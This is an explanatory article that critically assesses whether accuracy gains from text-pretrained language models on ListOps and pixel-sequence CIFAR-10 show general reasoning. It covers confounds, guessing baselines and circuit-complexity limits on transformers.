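# What accuracy gains on ListOps and image tasks show about general reasoning in language models

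## The claim and the two tests behind it

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or a missing one. In *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) further trained four such models (T5, BART, BERT and GPT-2) on tasks that contain no language, chiefly nested arithmetic and small images read one pixel at a time. The models scored well above published results for models that had never seen text, and the researchers inferred that a language model "had acquired implicit general reasoning" before it was trained on either task.

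The four models have between 110 and 220 million parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. This is small compared with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion.

### What a transformer does with a sequence

All four models are transformers, and so are most of the models they were compared with. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. In the tasks here, each token is a digit, a bracket or the brightness of one pixel.

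The input embedding comes first. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) describes it as a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model replaces token number *i* with row *i*, and from then on handles only vectors. In the base version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 entries. The model also adds a code for each token's position, since the order of the tokens would otherwise be lost.

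A stack of layers then transforms the vectors. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network. For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* puts on token *j* depends on how well the query of one fits the key of the other:

```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)
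```

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The new vector for token *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the usual example, given in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), the word "river" nearby helps to settle which kind of "bank" a sentence is about. The feedforward network then processes each position separately. Attention is therefore the only way for information to pass between tokens, such as from a digit inside a bracket to the operation outside it.

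At the end, an output layer turns the final vectors into an answer. During pretraining, it produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. For a task with ten possible answers, researchers usually replace it with a new output layer that produces ten scores.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning, freezing

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts text and its weights are adjusted to reduce the error. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the ones before it, while BERT fills in hidden tokens. Fine-tuning starts from these weights and continues training on the task's labelled examples. Training from scratch uses the same examples but starts from random weights.

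A frozen model sits in between. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers after language pretraining. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position codes and the small scaling parameters between the layers. On one image task, these made up about 0.086% of the model's 124 million parameters. The model therefore has to perform each task with attention and feedforward weights learned only from text.

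*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) varies freezing and pretraining independently, which gives four settings, frozen or unfrozen, each with pretrained or random weights. The frozen random model shows how much a few trained parameters can do around layers that were never trained.

### ListOps

Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, built the arithmetic test to find out whether a model can parse, that is, work out which symbols belong together. Each expression opens a bracket, names an operation, lists the inputs and closes the bracket, and any input can itself be a bracketed expression. There are four operations:

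- MAX returns the largest item in the list.
- MIN returns the smallest.
- MED returns the median.
- SUM_MOD adds the items and keeps only the last digit, so 9 and 8 give 7.

The answer is always a single digit, which makes the task a choice among ten classes. A second 2023 paper from the same group as the claim, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, sets out the standard way to solve an expression: work out the inner lists first and put each result in the place of its list. On a short expression with all four operations, that goes as follows:

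```
        [ SUM_MOD 4 [ MAX 3 [ MIN 8 6 7 ] 2 ] 5 [ MED 9 1 3 ] ]
Step 1  [ SUM_MOD 4 [ MAX 3 6 2 ] 5 [ MED 9 1 3 ] ]
Step 2  [ SUM_MOD 4 6 5 3 ]
Answer  8
```

The calculation starts with the innermost list, where the smallest of 8, 6 and 7 is 6. Then MAX gives 6 and MED gives 3. The four remaining digits add up to 18, and SUM_MOD keeps only the last digit, 8. The first operation in the string is therefore calculated last. The 3 and the 2 in the MAX list could be any digits up to 6 without changing the answer.

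Nangia and Bowman had reason to expect nesting to be hard. A network that reads from left to right has to keep track of every open operation, so its memory load grows with the expression's depth. A network that already has the bracket structure needs to hold only one partial list at a time. Their training set had 90,000 expressions with an average depth of 9.6. They knew of no reasonably effective strategy that differed much from solving the brackets in order.

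The 2023 claim rests on a longer version of ListOps. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) generated it for *Long Range Arena* (LRA), a benchmark suite for comparing transformer variants designed for long inputs. They were not studying transfer from language and declared pretraining out of scope. Their expressions run from 500 to 2,000 tokens. (Their text lists the operations as MAX, MEAN, MEDIAN and SUM_MOD, but the example beside it uses MIN, so "MEAN" looks like a slip.) *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) reports 96,000 expressions for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, written with 17 distinct symbols. According to *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), an operation in the LRA test can take up to ten inputs, against five in the usual ListOps training data.

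### Images as a row of pixels

The second test uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the LRA version, each picture is a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image. Its rows, laid end to end, form a sequence of 1,024 tokens, from which the model has to name the class. Vertically adjacent pixels are 32 places apart in this sequence, and nothing in the input marks them as neighbours.

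Tay and colleagues made the task even harder by treating the 256 brightness levels as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that level 100 is closer to level 101 than to level 250. They also ruled out any extra image-processing module in front of the transformer. The usual split is 45,000 pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. *Flexformer* (2026) still uses both tests with the same splits.

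Researchers who report scores on this task don't all feed in the pixels the same way. Lu and colleagues gave the model each pixel's brightness as a number, which preserves the ordering. In the 2023 study, the pixel values went in as integers through the language model's own word embeddings, so the model received each one as a vector learned from text.

### The inference in steps

The reasoning from scores to "implicit general reasoning" takes up a few sentences in the 2023 paper. Spelled out, it goes like this:

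1. The pretrained model scores higher on the task than models trained from scratch.
2. Scoring higher on the task takes some ability X. For ListOps, X is reasoning over hierarchical structure; for the images, it is relating pixels to one another in two dimensions.
3. Pretraining on text caused the higher score.
4. So pretraining on text gave the model X.

The claim that the reasoning is "general" rests on a further inference that whatever the model acquired must be broad, because the gains appear on tasks that have little in common (a third task involved protein structure). Ballout and colleagues are more cautious when presenting the results, where they use "hint" and "suggest", than in the introduction, where they say the ListOps improvement shows that the models learned hierarchical reasoning from language.

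Each step needs different evidence. Step 1 compares two scores, and the only question is whether the lower one comes from another group's published table or from a run of the same model without pretraining.

Step 2 is a claim about the test, not about language pretraining. The relevant evidence is how well a model can score without ability X, whether a model's accuracy holds up on longer expressions, and whether it can do all four operations or just the easy ones. Looking inside the fine-tuned model also helps, since a model that solves the inner brackets first should show some trace of doing so.

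Step 3 is a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison in which only pretraining changes. A second comparison, which replaces the text with other pretraining data, then tests whether language in particular contributed to the effect.

Step 4 does not follow automatically. Fine-tuning on ListOps shows the model 96,000 solved expressions. Perhaps the model learns X from these, and pretraining only supplies weights that make this learning faster or more reliable. In that case pretraining helped the model to acquire X, but the claim that the model had X beforehand is false. Frozen models help to test this because they have so few trainable parameters with which to learn anything new. Models pretrained on data with no plausible reasoning content also help. If they gain as much, good starting weights are the more likely explanation.

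### What goes into a transfer gain

Steps 1 and 3 use the transfer gain, which is the pretrained model's accuracy minus that of a model trained from scratch, in percentage points. In the 2023 study, this gain was about 27 points on ListOps and 14 on the images.

An accuracy belongs to a whole set-up, however, and the starting weights are only one part of it. Write A(text, S) for the accuracy of a model that starts from text-pretrained weights in set-up S, and A(random, S′) for one that starts from random weights in set-up S′. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the gain in two:

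```
gain = A(text, S) − A(random, S′)
     = [ A(text, S) − A(random, S) ] + [ A(random, S) − A(random, S′) ]
```

The first bracket is the effect of pretraining. The second is the difference between two ways of training from scratch, which can be large if S and S′ differ. Such a difference is a confound because it could have produced the gain by itself. There are at least five possible confounds.

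Architecture is the most visible of these. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* collects LRA results for models with no language pretraining, whose accuracies range from 16% to 63% on ListOps and from 38% to 90% on the images. Architecture doesn't explain all of that spread, since the low scores mostly come from the original 2020 runs and the high ones from later groups who tuned their own models. Still, the whole 2023 gain on either task fits within that range.

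The models also differ in size. The LRA models for ListOps had six layers and vectors of length 512, or roughly 19 million parameters in the layers, while the T5 model in the 2023 study had 220 million. Lu and colleagues compared a 12-layer GPT-2 with a published image score from a 3-layer transformer. They chose the smaller baseline because a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch did badly on these images. It isn't obvious whether the size difference raises or lowers the measured gain, because matching sizes without care can make the from-scratch model look worse than it should.

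The results also depend on tuning, above all of the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Lu and colleagues used a single rate for nearly all their tasks. When Rothermel and colleagues repeated the ListOps experiment across a wide range of rates, the four settings ranked in a different order at every rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001. The rest of the training procedure also affects accuracy. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) kept the LRA transformer's configuration but first trained it to predict missing tokens in the task's own inputs, a procedure called self-pretraining. This raised its ListOps accuracy from 36% to about 60% without any natural-language text, so the published baseline was far below what that model could do.

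The input embedding can matter just as much. Tay and colleagues replaced their table of 256 brightness symbols with a small convolutional layer, which combines neighbouring pixels, and the same transformer's accuracy on the images rose from 42% to 75%. That gain is more than twice the 2023 image gain, and it came from changing only the input. The embedding is also hard to place in the split above, because a pretrained model can bring its own. If the word vectors for "100" and "101" already lie close together, part of the gain does come from pretraining on text and step 3 holds, though it would be odd to call that part reasoning.

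Format is the last, and the easiest to overlook. Rothermel and colleagues found that the code Lu and colleagues had released cut every ListOps expression to 512 tokens, though the expressions run to 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets. Without those brackets an expression can be ambiguous:

```
[ MAX 2 [ MIN 4 7 ] 9 ]   →  9
[ MAX 2 [ MIN 4 7 9 ] ]   →  4
```

Without the closing brackets, both lines become the same string, so no model could get both right. The 2023 study has a milder mismatch. Its average for the four pretrained models comes from expressions of 200 to 500 tokens, while the from-scratch average beside it is the LRA figure for the full-length task.

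Tay and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They allowed others to copy their results table only if the new model kept the same size, used no pretraining and left the basic set-up of the task alone. A study of transfer from language breaks the second condition, so it has to get its from-scratch score another way. It can do this with a matched comparison, in which S and S′ are the same and the second bracket is zero. A pretrained model and a randomly initialized one may do best at different learning rates, so both should get the same tuning search, and each should be judged at its own best setting.

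## What a ListOps or pixel-image score measures

A matched comparison can establish that pretraining on text raised a score. Showing that the model also reasons over brackets, or relates pixels in two dimensions, requires ruling out other explanations for the gain. Both tests allow shortcuts, some of which yield surprisingly high scores.

### How ListOps earned its reputation

Nangia and Bowman built ListOps in 2018 to test latent-tree models. Such a model receives a plain string, chooses a tree structure for it without being shown the correct one, and combines the tokens in the order set by the tree. These models classified ordinary sentences well, but earlier work had found that their trees followed no recognizable grammar. The sentence tasks may not have required good trees, or the models may have been unable to learn them. Nangia and Bowman wanted a task that a model would fail without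 the right tree.

The researchers checked the task with two reference models. An LSTM reads tokens from left to right and keeps a fixed-size memory. A TreeLSTM uses similar units but works up a tree, and the researchers gave it the correct tree. If ListOps tests parsing, the TreeLSTM should nearly solve it and the LSTM should not.

| Model | Source of the tree | Average of four runs | Best score |
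|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM | supplied | not reported | 98.7% |
| LSTM | none | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| RL-SPINN (latent-tree) | chosen by the model | 60.7% | 64.8% |
| ST-Gumbel (latent-tree) | chosen by the model | 57.6% | 61.0% |

The TreeLSTM reached 94.7% with vectors of only 48 numbers, while the LSTM stayed near 74% with 1,024. Nangia and Bowman took the gap of about 25 points as proof that the task works. They concluded that the two latent-tree models may be incapable of learning to parse. The trees supported this conclusion, since those from separate training runs of the same model agreed with one another about as poorly as random trees do.

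By the standard of 2018, an accuracy of 60% or 74% counted as failure to parse. Accuracy in that range was also a poor guide to how well a model parsed. RL-SPINN's best run produced trees that overlapped heavily with the correct ones (71 on a scale where 100 is identical, against 24 for random trees), but its accuracy was still about ten points below that of an LSTM that builds no trees.

These numbers don't apply directly to the Long Range Arena version of ListOps. Its expressions and lists are longer, which makes the answers harder to compute but easier to guess.

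### What the outermost operation gives away

The outermost operation is the easiest to find because it opens the string. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a common way of preparing the LRA data in which each opening bracket and its operation form a single token. The first token then identifies the outermost operation, and a model that reads only that token can still do much better than chance.

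Suppose the outermost operation is MAX and its list holds *k* digits, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9. The answer is 9 unless every digit misses it:

```
P(MAX = 9) = 1 − 0.9^k

k = 2:   19%
k = 5:   41%
k = 10:  65%
```

Always guessing 9 for MAX is right about 45% of the time, averaged over list lengths from 2 to 10. Always guessing 0 for MIN is right equally often. Medians cluster in the middle, and if a median such as 4.5 rounds down, the best guess is 4, which is right about 21% of the time. For SUM_MOD, every last digit is equally likely, so any guess is right 10% of the time.

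| Outermost operation | Best guess | Calculated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 9 | 45% |
| MIN | 0 | 45% |
| MED | 4 | 21% |
| SUM_MOD | any digit | 10% |
| All four, equally frequent | | 30% |

This calculation uses assumptions that fit the LRA data only in part. The upper limit of ten inputs is correct. Assuming that the operations are equally frequent is reasonable, because Nangia and Bowman balanced them and Tay and colleagues write that they followed the same generation steps. The lower limit of two inputs and the equal weight on every length are guesses about the generator.

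Two of the simplifications probably make 30% an underestimate. First, expressions must be at least 500 tokens long, so their outermost lists tend to have more inputs. Second, many inputs are the results of inner lists, and these results are not uniformly distributed. Under the same assumptions, an inner list with a randomly chosen operation returns 9 about 14% of the time instead of 10%. Extra 9s and 0s among the inputs make the guesses for MAX and MIN, respectively, more likely to be correct.

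The actual label frequencies confirm the direction. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) plots the answers in LRA ListOps separately for each outermost operation. Guessing 0, 4 or 9 from that operation alone is right around 36% of the time. Always answering 0, or always answering 9, is right around 17% of the time. If every outermost list has eight inputs, the formula gives 37% and 17%, very close to both figures. This match doesn't establish that the lists have eight inputs, because skewed inner results would have much the same effect.

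These baselines suggest a different reading of the original LRA scores. The eleven models fall into two groups, four scoring between 16% and 18% and seven between 34% and 37%. Miralles-González and colleagues point out that a model could get almost exactly these scores by always giving the same answer or by guessing from the outermost operation, respectively. Tay and colleagues had compared the models with random chance, which they considered a low bar that the better models had clearly passed, and suggested that some designs might handle hierarchical data better than others.

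The models in the upper group may not all have used exactly this guess, and they could have got some of those answers by other means. Still, a transfer gain measured from the plain transformer's 36% may start from a model that learned little more than to look at the first token. The average over all eleven models, 29%, is an even odder baseline because it mixes two kinds of guessing.

### Between guessing and evaluating

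A score well above 36% requires more than the first token, but it doesn't require solving the whole expression. A model could, for instance, replace each inner list with its most likely value and then evaluate only the outermost list:

```
[ MAX 3 [ MIN ... ] 6 [ MIN ... ] ]
[ MAX 3 0 6 0 ]   →  6
```

The answer here is right about 97% of the time without the model processing the contents of the two inner lists, which might run to hundreds of tokens. This is because a MIN over 2 to 10 uniform digits returns 6 or less almost 99% of the time. Using the same shortcut one level further down would be right even more often. The task therefore allows many intermediate strategies between guessing and full parsing. A model can improve gradually by using more of the structure, and its accuracy alone won't show how many levels it uses.

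SUM_MOD is the exception, because an error of one in any input changes the last digit of the sum, so approximate values for the inner lists are useless. If the four operations are equally common in the outermost position, a model that is perfect on MAX, MIN and MED and guesses on SUM_MOD scores 77.5%. The total score shows that a model can do sums at all only if it is above that level.

The best models in the LRA literature, at around 63%, are below it. Miralles-González and colleagues broke down the answers of one such transformer and found that it was still guessing on SUM_MOD and had improved only on the other three operations. On those, it had learned to recognize when the most frequent answer was wrong and to move its prediction up or down. This improves on the first-token guess and must involve some use of the inputs. But the replacement trick would produce results much like these,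 and at least for MAX and MIN, the breakdown doesn't show whether the model used that trick or evaluated carefully with occasional mistakes.

### Why fixed depth matters

There is a separate, theoretical reason to doubt that a transformer learns the complete ListOps procedure. ListOps contains a classic problem, the evaluation of logical formulas. Keep only the digits 0 and 1, and read MIN as AND and MAX as OR:

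```
[ MAX 0 [ MIN 1 1 0 ] [ MIN 1 1 ] ]
0 OR (1 AND 1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)  =  1
```

A formula may also contain NOT, but standard rules of logic let us move every NOT onto the constants, where it swaps 0 and 1. A model that could evaluate every ListOps expression could therefore evaluate every formula of this kind.

Complexity theory describes the difficulty of such problems with circuits. In the definition that *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives, a Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Depth roughly measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Two classes of problems matter here:

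- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input, and a gate can check whether the number of ones among its inputs passes a threshold.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that formula evaluation is in NC1. It is among the hardest problems there, so if TC0 circuits could evaluate formulas, they could solve every problem in NC1.

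A transformer resembles a circuit of constant depth because each layer processes all tokens at once and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers whose internal numbers use a logarithmic number of bits can solve only problems in TC0, and attributes this limit to their parallel design. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate ListOps expressions of unlimited nesting in one pass.

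Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which studies a related problem on trees, treats the general TC0 case as open. The field has moved quickly since then. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists results from OpenAI's internal model in *OpenAI Math* (2026), but as of October 7, none of its 40 theoretical computer science headings reports a proof that the classes differ.

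The limit also depends on the model answering directly. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) includes whether the model may write intermediate tokens in its list of modelling choices that affect such results. A model that writes down the result of each inner list gets additional steps for every list it solves. The fine-tuned models in the transfer studies cannot do this because they have to answer in one pass.

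The theorems do not rule out a perfect LRA score, because their limit concerns inputs that grow without bound and LRA expressions stop at 2,000 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is only about 11. If one layer could evaluate every list whose inputs are already digits, twelve layers could evaluate brackets nested twelve deep. In practice, that step may take more than one layer.

For the same reason, a perfect score would not prove that a model has learned hierarchical evaluation in general. The model could be using a procedure that fails beyond a certain depth, or it could have enough capacity to fit the examples. In *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2023) trained large transformers on LRA data that included the validation examples and reached nearly 100% accuracy, which shows little more than that the networks can fit these examples. They concluded that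 transformers do badly on LRA because they generalize poorly from the training data. A test of general hierarchical evaluation needs expressions that are longer and more deeply nested than any the model trained on.

### Cues in a row of pixels

For images, the equivalent of the outermost operation is any feature that correlates with the class and can be used without understanding shape. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Many airplanes appear against a bright, even sky, so a model could use the average brightness of all 1,024 pixels as weak evidence for "airplane". Shuffling the pixels would not change this average. The model could also learn that a bright top and a dark bottom suggest an outdoor scene, which requires knowing each pixel's position but not comparing pixels with each other.

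Texture is slightly harder to detect. Sky and painted metal produce long runs of nearly equal pixel values along a row, while fur and leaves produce many small jumps. A model can detect this difference by comparing each pixel only with the next few in the same row.

Smoothness also helps, in a different way. Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, so averaging over neighbours suppresses noise and keeps most of the picture. A network that tends to do this from the start has less to learn from 45,000 training pictures, which matters because overfitting is a large part of what makes the task hard. In the original experiments by Tay and colleagues, the plain transformer got 69% of its training pictures right and 42% of the test pictures. The Linformer, another model they tested, got 97% and 39%.

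Changing the training data can therefore raise the score a lot. Miralles-González and colleagues trained a transformer with and without augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. The model scored 88% with augmentation and 59% without it. On ListOps, shuffling the inputs within each list, which leaves the answer unchanged, raised the transformer's score from 44% to 63%. Anything that reduces overfitting might have a similar effect, and good starting weights from text pretraining could well reduce it. The 14-point image gain in the 2023 study by Ballout and colleagues is about half the 29-point gain from augmentation.

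Access to two-dimensional structure helps a model. When Tay and colleagues gave the transformer position codes that reflect the distance between pixels in two dimensions, its accuracy rose from 42% to 62%. The original model evidently hadn't learned the layout well on its own. This shows that using spatial relations can raise a score, but not that a model with a higher score used them.

### How much of the input a model needs

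LRA is meant to test whether models can connect distant tokens. As evidence that it does, Tay and colleagues measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to in their best transformer for each task, and found that it was high on every task. But a model can attend to distant tokens without needing information from them. In the same study, a transformer that could attend only locally scored 41.5% on the images, one point below the transformer that could attend to the whole image. On ListOps, restricting attention this way lowered the score from 36%, the level reached by guessing from the operation, to 16%, about the level reached by always giving the same answer.

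Zimerman and Wolf built a preference for nearby tokens into attention. They multiplied the attention scores by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, at a different rate in each attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention within a layer). They also smoothed the attention weights by averaging each with its neighbours. Neither change adds trainable parameters. Accuracy on the images rose from 42% to 70%, and on ListOps from 36% to 53%.

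They then took the method apart, using a cheaper version that splits the input into blocks of 128 tokens:

| Version | ListOps | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance decay only | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Smoothing only | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Both | 46.2% | 64.9% |

Each part contributes on the images, but on ListOps smoothing alone does as well as the combination. It is hard to see why averaging attention weights over neighbouring tokens would teach a model anything about brackets, and Zimerman and Wolf don't offer an explanation specific to ListOps. Still, the result shows that a generic change to attention, with no pretraining and no knowledge of the task, can produce gains as large as those others attributed to language.

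Miralles-González and colleagues instead put a hard limit on distance by replacing attention with convolutions that cover only a fixed number of neighbours on either side. Six layers extend this reach sixfold, and the network then averages over all positions to choose a class. MEGA, the strongest model in their comparison, combines attention with a moving average over the sequence and has no such limit.

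| Reach on either side after six layers | Images | ListOps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 46.6% | 45.2% |
| 30 tokens | 64.5% | 50.6% |
| 60 tokens | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| 180 tokens | 83.6% | 52.7% |
| No limit (MEGA) | 90.4% | 63.1% |

In the table's top row, a reach of 12 gives each position a window of 25 pixels. This is less than one 32-pixel image row, so no window contains a pixel together with the one directly above or below it. The network can only collect features of short horizontal strips and average them, yet it beats the original LRA transformer, which had access to the entire image. The training recipes differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of architectures, but it shows that an image score in the forties doesn't require two-dimensional relations between neighbouring pixels. With a reach of 30, the network scores above 64%, which is more than a model in the low forties would score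 with the 2023 gain of 14 points.

Miralles-González and colleagues report that small convolutions achieve 84% of MEGA's accuracy on ListOps. That figure overstates how close they come, because the operation guess accounts for 36 points of every model's score. Above those 36 points, the network with a reach of 180 tokens closes about 60% of the gap to MEGA, and the one with a reach of 12 closes about a third. Extending the reach from 60 to 180 tokens adds almost nothing, so gaining the last ten points seems to require either much longer connections or something that convolutions do poorly. Still, a network with 25-token windows scores 45% on expressions at least 500 tokens long.

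Small convolutions don't do well on every benchmark. If they did, these results would be uninformative. On Pathfinder, an LRA task where the model has to decide whether a dashed line connects two dots, networks with smaller kernels stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, and even the network with the widest kernel reached only 72%, compared with 96% for MEGA.

In apparent conflict with this finding, Zimerman and Wolf found that shrinking the blocks within which their model could attend lowered accuracy on every task they tried, including ListOps and the image tasks. The two findings are probably compatible, because convolution windows overlap and let information travel further with every layer, whereas fixed blocks cut it off at the same boundaries each time. Both groups also say that a network can build distant relations from local ones. Long-range information therefore helps on these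 tasks, but a large share of the attainable score doesn't depend on it.

If ListOps and the image task drew on one general ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranks the original LRA models by different subsets of the tasks and finds that the top three often change. Only the plain transformer is in the top three for both ListOps and images. The Reformer has the best ListOps score and the worst image score, while the Sparse Transformer has the best image score but scores 17% on ListOps. These rankings provide no evidence for a shared ability, but they are only weak evidence against one, because the image scores lie within about six points of one another and the ListOps scores mostly reflect two ways of guessing.

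## Comparisons with scores published by others

Lu and colleagues (2021) and Ballout and colleagues (2023) took their ListOps and pixel-sequence scores for models trained from scratch from the original Long Range Arena (LRA) results. The 2021 model roughly tied with the published transformer, while most of the 2023 models beat it by a wide margin.

### A frozen GPT-2 on seven tasks

Lu and colleagues wanted to see how much of the computation that GPT-2 had learned from text would work on other data, so they trained only parts that cannot pass information between tokens. For standard CIFAR-10, which they fed in as patches of 4 by 4 pixels, these were the input layer (about 13,000 parameters), the output layer (8,000), the position codes (49,000) and the layer norms (37,000), which rescale the vectors between layers. The output layer reads only the last token's vector, so if an answer depends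 on several tokens, GPT-2's frozen attention has to combine the information from them.

Besides ListOps and two versions of CIFAR-10, the tasks included handwritten digits (MNIST), protein folds and two exercises on strings of bits. In bit memory, the model receives five 1,000-bit strings, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the missing bits. In bit XOR, it marks the positions where two five-bit strings differ.

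| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Transformer trained from scratch | Origin of the from-scratch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 100% | own run |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | own run |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 38% | LRA |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 99.1% | own run |
| CIFAR-10 in patches | 72.1% | 70.3% | own run |
| Pixel-sequence CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 42% | LRA |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9% | a protein benchmark |

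The 72.1% on patches comes from a 36-layer GPT-2, and the score beside it comes from a 3-layer transformer. The 12-layer GPT-2 used for the ListOps and pixel-sequence results scored 68.2% on patches, slightly below the 3-layer transformer.

### The argument for universal computation

Lu and colleagues asked whether language models are capable of "universal computation", which they define as "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities" (kinds of data, such as text or images). They concluded that GPT-2's attention layers may be suited to such computation, mainly because one set of frozen weights came close to fully trained transformers on all seven tasks.

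The researchers' most direct evidence comes from the bit tasks. The frozen model solved XOR perfectly even on strings of 256 bits, with each output position attending to the two bits it had to compare. In bit memory, the model attended to the stored string that resembled the damaged one. The attention weights behind these patterns had been trained only on text. The researchers found no easily interpretable patterns on the other tasks, including ListOps and the image tasks.

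Lu and colleagues also pointed to the LRA transformer's overfitting. On the pixel sequences, it classified 70% of the training pictures and 42% of the test pictures correctly, whereas the frozen model got 38.5% and 38.6%. They took the frozen model's small gap as a sign that its frozen layers provide representations that generalize. But the model got most of its training pictures wrong, so it hadn't learned the task well, and it may have had too few trainable parameters to memorize them. Lu and colleagues themselves describe it as underfitting and expected larger models to do better. On CIFAR-10 patches, accuracy did rise with size, from 68.2% at 12 layers to 69.8% at 24 and 72.1% at 36, but frozen models with random weights improved by a similar amount.

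The tie on ListOps is much weaker evidence. A model can score around 36% by looking only at the outermost operation, so both models may have reached 38% by doing little more than that. The 38% baseline is also slightly too high, since the LRA table lists 36.4% for the plain transformer and no ListOps score above 37.3%. The two models also read different inputs, because the frozen GPT-2 received expressions cut to 512 tokens.

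When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with other frozen language models, BERT scored 38.3% on ListOps, but T5's encoder scored 15.4% and Longformer 17.0%. These scores fall at the same two levels of guessing as the original LRA results. Two of the four frozen models didn't reach even the higher level, despite being pretrained on text. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that architecture can significantly affect the results.

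They argued that the comparison, if anything, favoured the from-scratch models, because Tay and colleagues had run extensive sweeps over training settings and they themselves had not. But Tay and colleagues mention those sweeps only for the image task, where they chose the one setting with the best average across all their models. The argument therefore applies to the image task, on which the frozen model lost by about three points.

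### Four fine-tuned language models

In their 2023 study, Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter. When Lu and colleagues did this earlier with GPT-2, without adjusting the learning rate, its accuracy fell to 35.8% on ListOps and 21.0% on the pixel sequences. Ballout and colleagues attribute their better results to the input layer, where they kept the embeddings learned from text.

The paper's first comparison is between T5-Base and the model with the highest LRA score on each task. The researchers trained T5 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and took the other settings from an earlier study in which T5 learned to add 60-digit numbers. T5 scored 64.2% on ListOps, against 37.3% for the Reformer, and 58.5% on the image task, against 44.2% for the Sparse Transformer. The gains would have been slightly larger if T5 had been compared with the plain transformer in the LRA table.

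The second comparison covers all four language models and uses ListOps expressions shortened to 200 to 500 tokens "for simplicity". Every token in an encoder can attend to the whole input, while a token in a decoder can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

| Model | Type | Parameters | ListOps, 200–500 tokens | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | encoder and decoder | 220 million | 65.4% | 58.5% |
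| BART | encoder and decoder | 140 million | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| BERT | encoder | 110 million | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 125 million | 43.2% | 62.0% |
| Best transformer from scratch | | | 39.5% | 44.2% |

The paper then reduces these results to averages: 58.7% for pretrained models against 29.0% for from-scratch models on ListOps, and 60.2% against 41.0% on the images. (The four image scores in the table average 60.0%.)

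Using a smaller model made little difference. T5-Small, with about 60 million parameters, scored 63.4% on ListOps and 57.6% on the images. Ballout and colleagues concluded that a fairly small language model acquires similar general knowledge, but they suggested that the two datasets may be too small for extra parameters to help.

Freezing mattered more. When the researchers trained only the layer norms and the output layer of T5-Small, about 2 million parameters, it scored 54.1% on ListOps and 45.7% on the images. They saw this as support for universal computation, since the frozen model still beat the best LRA scores. But its margin over those scores differs greatly between the tasks:

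| T5-Small's lead over the best LRA score | ListOps | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters trained | 26.1 points | 13.4 points |
| Main layers frozen | 16.8 points | 1.5 points |

With T5's layers frozen, nearly two thirds of its lead remains on ListOps, but almost none on the images. The paper says the models mapped relations between words onto relations between pixels. If T5 had already learned to do this from text, its frozen layers should have kept more of the lead on the images. The image result fits better with T5's starting weights helping it learn from the pictures.

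The third task, protein folds, adds little to the case for general knowledge. T5-Base scored 14.2%. The paper's introduction gives about 13% for the best from-scratch transformers, but its results table uses 9.0%, so the gain is either about one point or about five. Lu and colleagues had already listed an LSTM trained from scratch at 12%.

### What agreement between four architectures rules out

Ballout and colleagues tested four models to rule out architecture as the cause. The models differ in design and in how they learned from text, yet all four beat the transformers trained from scratch. The researchers argue that the cause is pretraining on language, which all four models share.

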